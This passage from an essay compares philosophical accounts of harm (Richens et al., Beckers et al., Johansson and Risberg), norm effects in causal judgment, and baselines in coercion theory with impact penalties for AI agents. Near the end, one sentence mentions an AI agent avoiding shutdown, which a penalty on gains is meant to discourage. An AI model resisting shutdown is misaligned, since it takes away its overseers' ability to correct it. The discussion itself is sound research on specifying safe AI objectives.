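Neglect is a harder case for this account, because an owner who leaves a dog to starve has done nothing to it. Immerman answers that neglect can be very wrong without being a harm. This keeps the baseline free of moral assumptions, but a rule against harming would then not require the owner to feed the dog.

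### Harm relative to a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, leave the comparison open. Their definition produces a number only after someone has named a default action:

harm = expected value of max(U(result of the default action) − U(actual result), 0)

Here U measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. The calculation requires a causal model that predicts how the same person would have fared under the default.

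Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Among 100 patients, the results are as follows:

- With no treatment, 50 recover.
- With treatment 1, those 50 still recover. So do 30 of the other 50, which makes 80.
- With treatment 2, 10 of the 50 who would have recovered die of the allergy. Of the other 50, 40 recover, which again makes 80.

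The two treatments have the same recovery rate. But of every 100 patients treated, treatment 2 kills 10 who would have lived without treatment, while treatment 1 kills none. If survival is worth 1 and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The recovery rates match because treatment 2 also saves 10 more patients per 100 who would have died without treatment.

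Richens and colleagues then subtract harm from the agent's objective:

score = U − λ × harm

This has the same form as an impact penalty that counts only losses, with the default action as the baseline and λ as the penalty weight. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. The researchers also tried the method on a model of the drug aripiprazole built from clinical trials, with a zero dose as the default. They found that a lower dose could reduce the expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the benefit.

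In another of their examples, an AI assistant without such a reference point interferes with an investment. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take about $100. Her assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return her $80. A risk-averse assistant, which loses points for variation in her return, never makes the $10 trade. If it is risk-averse enough, it cancels the investment, because it treats the market's ordinary swings as if it had caused them. An assistant penalized for harm, where the default is to leave the investment alone, never lowers her expected return. If the penalty is large enough, it makes the $10 trade.

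### Who chooses the default

Richens and colleagues solve the omission problem by choosing a default that fits the roles of the people involved. If Alice has no obligation to give Bob her golf clubs, the default is that she keeps them, and keeping them does no harm. But if Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, and keeping them does harm. Immerman's comparison with doing nothing misses this harm because keeping the clubs counts as doing nothing.

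The choice of default also changes the harm in the disease example. Suppose a patient gets no treatment and dies. If a passing stranger decided not to treat them, the default is no treatment and the harm is 0. If a doctor ignored guidelines that required treatment 1, the default is treatment 1, which would have cured 60% of the patients who die without it, so the harm is 0.6. The harm differs only because the doctor had a duty to treat the patient and the stranger did not.

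The default can differ from what duty requires. If a doctor follows the guidelines and gives treatment 2, and the patient dies of the allergy, Richens and colleagues would measure the drug's effect by comparing the result with no treatment. They give no general method for choosing a default. They regard the choice as part of the question, just as "was the treatment effective?" can't be answered until someone specifies a comparison.

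A modeler may also have to choose which causal paths to count. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob just before Eve would have stolen $2 from him. Now suppose instead that Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't reach them, shoots him to spare him the pain. The two cases have the same causal structure, because in each Alice does something bad to Bob that prevents something worse. Yet people tend to say that she harmed him in the first case but not in the second. To match these judgments, Richens and colleagues ignore Alice's effect on Eve in the first case and include it in the second.

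### Harm relative to a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, put the reference point in the outcome instead of the action. They assign each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and choose a default utility, the level below which an outcome can count as harm. An act harms a person if it meets two conditions:

1. The person's outcome is below the default utility.
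2. The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is "strict" if, in addition, that alternative would not have left the person even worse off.

Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that holds some facts fixed. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so a simple counterfactual account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. On that assumption, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death.

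The default utility also deals with the golf clubs example. If Bob has no claim to the clubs, the default is the utility of having none, and he hasn't fallen below it. But if the owner is a professional golfer who has bought a loyal caddy new clubs before every season, the default could be the utility of having the clubs, and withholding them would be a harm. Beckers and colleagues make a similar point about a diner who leaves no tip. The waiter is harmed in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

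Beckers and colleagues don't offer a rule for choosing the default, and they write that "reasonable people can disagree" about such choices. For example, people can agree on a patient's diagnosis, the prognosis and what the doctor did, but still disagree about whether the doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the right default. Death might fall below a default set at the level of an ordinary life, but not below one set at the level of the patient's present suffering.

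In their example of a self-driving car, the disagreement is partly about which alternatives the car had. The car detects a stationary vehicle ahead and will hit it in 8 seconds. Its makers assume that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence and injures Bob, the driver. Suppose being unhurt has a utility of 1, the injury 0.5 and the collision 0. If the default is being unhurt and the car could only hit the fence or drive on, it harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, since driving on would have been worse. Bob claims that he could have avoided both the fence and the collision if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes that option, the harm is strict. Engineers could test whether drivers can react in 8 seconds, but a test wouldn't settle whether being unhurt is the right default.

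### The dispute over defaults

Beckers and colleagues object that if harm is measured against a default action, the default itself can never count as harmful. Suppose a doctor prescribes a standard drug, and the patient has a very rare reaction that is far worse than the original illness. The obvious default is to prescribe the standard drug, as the doctor did, so the measured harm is 0 even though the drug clearly harmed the patient. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the no-op likewise can never count as harmful.

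Richens and colleagues replied that an act trivially does no harm compared with itself, but that this doesn't make the act harmless. Anyone who wants to know what the drug did can compare it with no drug. In the expanded version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2024), Beckers and colleagues asked what then makes a default legitimate, since there is little point in having one if any action can serve as the default. The question is fair, but it also applies to their own account, because they leave the default utility to the modeler.

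The two definitions still give different answers when both defaults are fixed. Suppose Eve plans to rob Bob but wouldn't dare if he were holding a golf club. Alice, who doesn't know this, keeps her clubs, and Eve robs Bob. For Richens and colleagues, Alice's obligations haven't changed, so she still only failed to benefit him. For Beckers and colleagues, Alice's decision harmed Bob because it was one cause of his being worse off than someone who has no clubs and hasn't been robbed.

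Beckers and colleagues add that calling this a harm doesn't blame Alice. They use the word in a morally neutral sense, in which a forest fire can also do harm, and they accuse Richens and colleagues of mixing harm with blame. A designer has to decide whether a penalty should track harm or blame, because a robot in Alice's position would be penalized for the robbery under only one of the two groups' definitions.

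### Harm without a comparison

Some philosophers conclude that it is a mistake to search for the right comparison when defining harm. Rabenberg's *Harm* explains that Seana Shiffrin defines harm as a condition that severely conflicts with a person's will or cuts them off from it. Johansson and Risberg propose a simpler definition: an event harms a person if it adversely affects their well-being.

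They support this with cases in which the usual comparisons fail. The Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes, and would otherwise have sprayed both. Batman is better off than he would otherwise have been, but the gas still affected him badly. In another case, Batman gives Robin a very good set of golf clubs, and would otherwise have given him an even better one. Robin is worse off than he would have been, but the gift affected him well.

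An obvious objection is that "adversely affects" only restates what a theory of harm should explain. Johansson and Risberg reply that we understand the phrase from its use in other subjects, such as the effect of a stock market crash on the economy. They add that their account has consequences, because it rules out the main rival theories. They grant that it is less informative than those theories, and suggest that philosophers may have to lower their expectations.

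They count it as an advantage that the account doesn't settle unclear cases. When Batman keeps a set of golf clubs that he might have given to Robin, they think it may be best to suspend judgment about whether he harmed Robin. A philosopher can do that, but a program that computes a penalty has to subtract some number, and subtracting 0 treats the act as harmless.

Johansson and Risberg also object to the idea that harm depends on context. An agent either performs an act or doesn't, so it is hard to see how anyone could follow a rule against harming if the same act were harmful in one context and harmless in another. This is less of a problem if an engineer fixes one default before the agent acts, because the agent then has a rule it can follow. Someone else could still have chosen a different default.

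### Norms in judgments of causation

Krakovna defended the baseline by arguing that it only filters out effects the agent didn't cause. This argument is most persuasive if causation is a plain matter of fact, but experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe and others suggest that ordinary judgments about causes depend partly on rules.

In 2008, Knobe and Ben Fraser gave 18 students a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take the pens, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Both groups take them, despite the receptionist's reminders to the professors. One morning a professor and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and finds no pens left.

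The students rated how far they agreed that each person had caused the problem, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant. Each had taken one pen, as people in their jobs usually did. The main difference was that the professor had broken a rule.

One reply is that the students were expressing blame. The psychologist Mark Alicke had found a similar effect in 1992, with a story about a driver who speeds home and has an accident. People were more likely to name the driver as the main cause if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he wanted to hide a present for his parents. His motive made no difference to the collision, so Alicke concluded that people exaggerate the causal role of someone they want to blame.

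The blame theory can't easily explain a later experiment by Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe. In it, a machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch its battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch the battery. When both did, people were more inclined to call the red wire the cause, though nobody blames a wire. A defender of the blame theory could still say that people use the word "cause" loosely, to point out whatever needs fixing.

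An inaction baseline doesn't reproduce these judgments. If either the professor or the assistant had done nothing, there would have been a pen on the desk, so a penalty for the missing pen would apply equally to both. This partly supports Krakovna, because an engineer can work out what depends on an agent's action without knowing the office rules. But it also means that the filter doesn't pick out "what the agent caused" as most people would understand it. If a robot does the assistant's job, and its owner thinks it shouldn't be penalized for taking pens it was allowed to take, the designer has to include the rule about who may take them.

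Beckers and colleagues describe a case where the filter removes too much. An officer must decide whether to order two soldiers to shoot someone. One soldier will obey, while the other is a spy who will do the opposite of whatever the officer orders. The victim therefore dies either way, so the order makes no difference compared with silence. Yet most people would say that the order caused the death if the officer gave it, while it sounds much less plausible to say that the officer's silence would have caused it. They note that a common way to separate such cases is to add norms to the theory of causation, but they set the problem aside.

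### Threats, offers and existing entitlements

Theories of coercion need a baseline to tell a threat from an offer. In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, Robert Nozick proposed that a threat makes the consequences of refusing worse than they would have been in the "normal and expected course of events", while an offer makes the consequences of accepting better. "Expected" can mean "predicted" or "required" here, as it could for the robot that broke a cup every week.

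Nozick saw that what usually happens can differ from what morality requires. Suppose a slave owner beats a slave every day, and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beating. Nozick suggested using whichever baseline the recipient of the proposal would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

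Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion* used a moralized baseline, which depends on people's rights and obligations. Suppose a man in a boat tells a drowning swimmer that he will rescue him only for $10,000. If the man has a duty to rescue the swimmer for free, this is a threat, because he would leave the swimmer worse off than the swimmer is entitled to be. If he has no such duty, it is an offer, even if it is a greedy one. Two people who agree on all the facts can therefore disagree about whether this is coercion, because they disagree about the man's duty.

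Critics objected that a baseline set by what people are owed reverses the explanation. People often say an act was wrong because it was coercive, but on this account they must know what was owed before they can call the act coercive. Immerman notes a similar circularity in the moral minimum, since a theory that defines harm through duty can't then explain the duty not to harm.

Cass Sunstein argued in his 1987 article *Lochner's Legacy* that judges in constitutional cases had relied on a baseline without recognizing it as one. The article discusses a period when the US Supreme Court struck down various labor laws, including a limit on bakers' working hours in *Lochner v. New York* (1905). In Sunstein's reading, the Court treated the existing distribution of wealth and the entitlements of the common law as natural, so a law that left them alone seemed neutral, while one that changed them seemed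 to take from one group to benefit another. But the common law was also a set of government decisions about who owned what.

Suppose an employer pays a worker $10 a day and the worker needs $15 to live on. A law requiring $15 takes $5 a day from the employer if the baseline is the existing wage. If the baseline is a living wage, the absence of the law gives the employer a $5 subsidy, which somebody else has to make up. The Court described low wages as a subsidy to employers in 1937, when it upheld a minimum wage for women. The legal scholar David Bernstein has disputed Sunstein's history, arguing that the earlier justices upheld many laws that changed common-law rules. His argument concerns what the judges were thinking and doesn't change the $5 calculation under either baseline.

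### Judging an act and training an agent

These accounts resemble machine penalties in the structure of the problem more than in other respects. In both fields, an agent judged against a past state is blamed for changes it didn't make, while one judged against a prediction of what would have happened otherwise can be excused for damage it did if something else was about to do the same damage.

Theories of harm start from a person's well-being, whereas impact measures start from states of the world or the agent's abilities, often because the designer doesn't know what is good for anyone. For the same reason, some penalties count gains as well as losses, which would be strange in a theory of harm. *Harm and Its Moral Significance* (Shiffrin, 2012) argues that preventing harm seems to matter more morally than providing comparable benefits. Turner and colleagues' penalty on gains doesn't contradict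 this, because it is meant to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown, not to protect anyone's well-being.

The larger difference is that a philosopher's verdict doesn't have to motivate the person being judged. Immerman describes someone who poisons your drink, then changes their mind and knocks the glass out of your hand, startling you and causing a minor injury. Compared with doing nothing at that moment, knocking the glass away benefits you. That seems right as a judgment of the second act, and a court can judge the poisoning separately.

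A trained agent responds only to the total penalty. With the stepwise inaction baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for your death when it poisons the drink, so it gains nothing by then knocking the glass away, just as the car gained nothing by braking at the red light.
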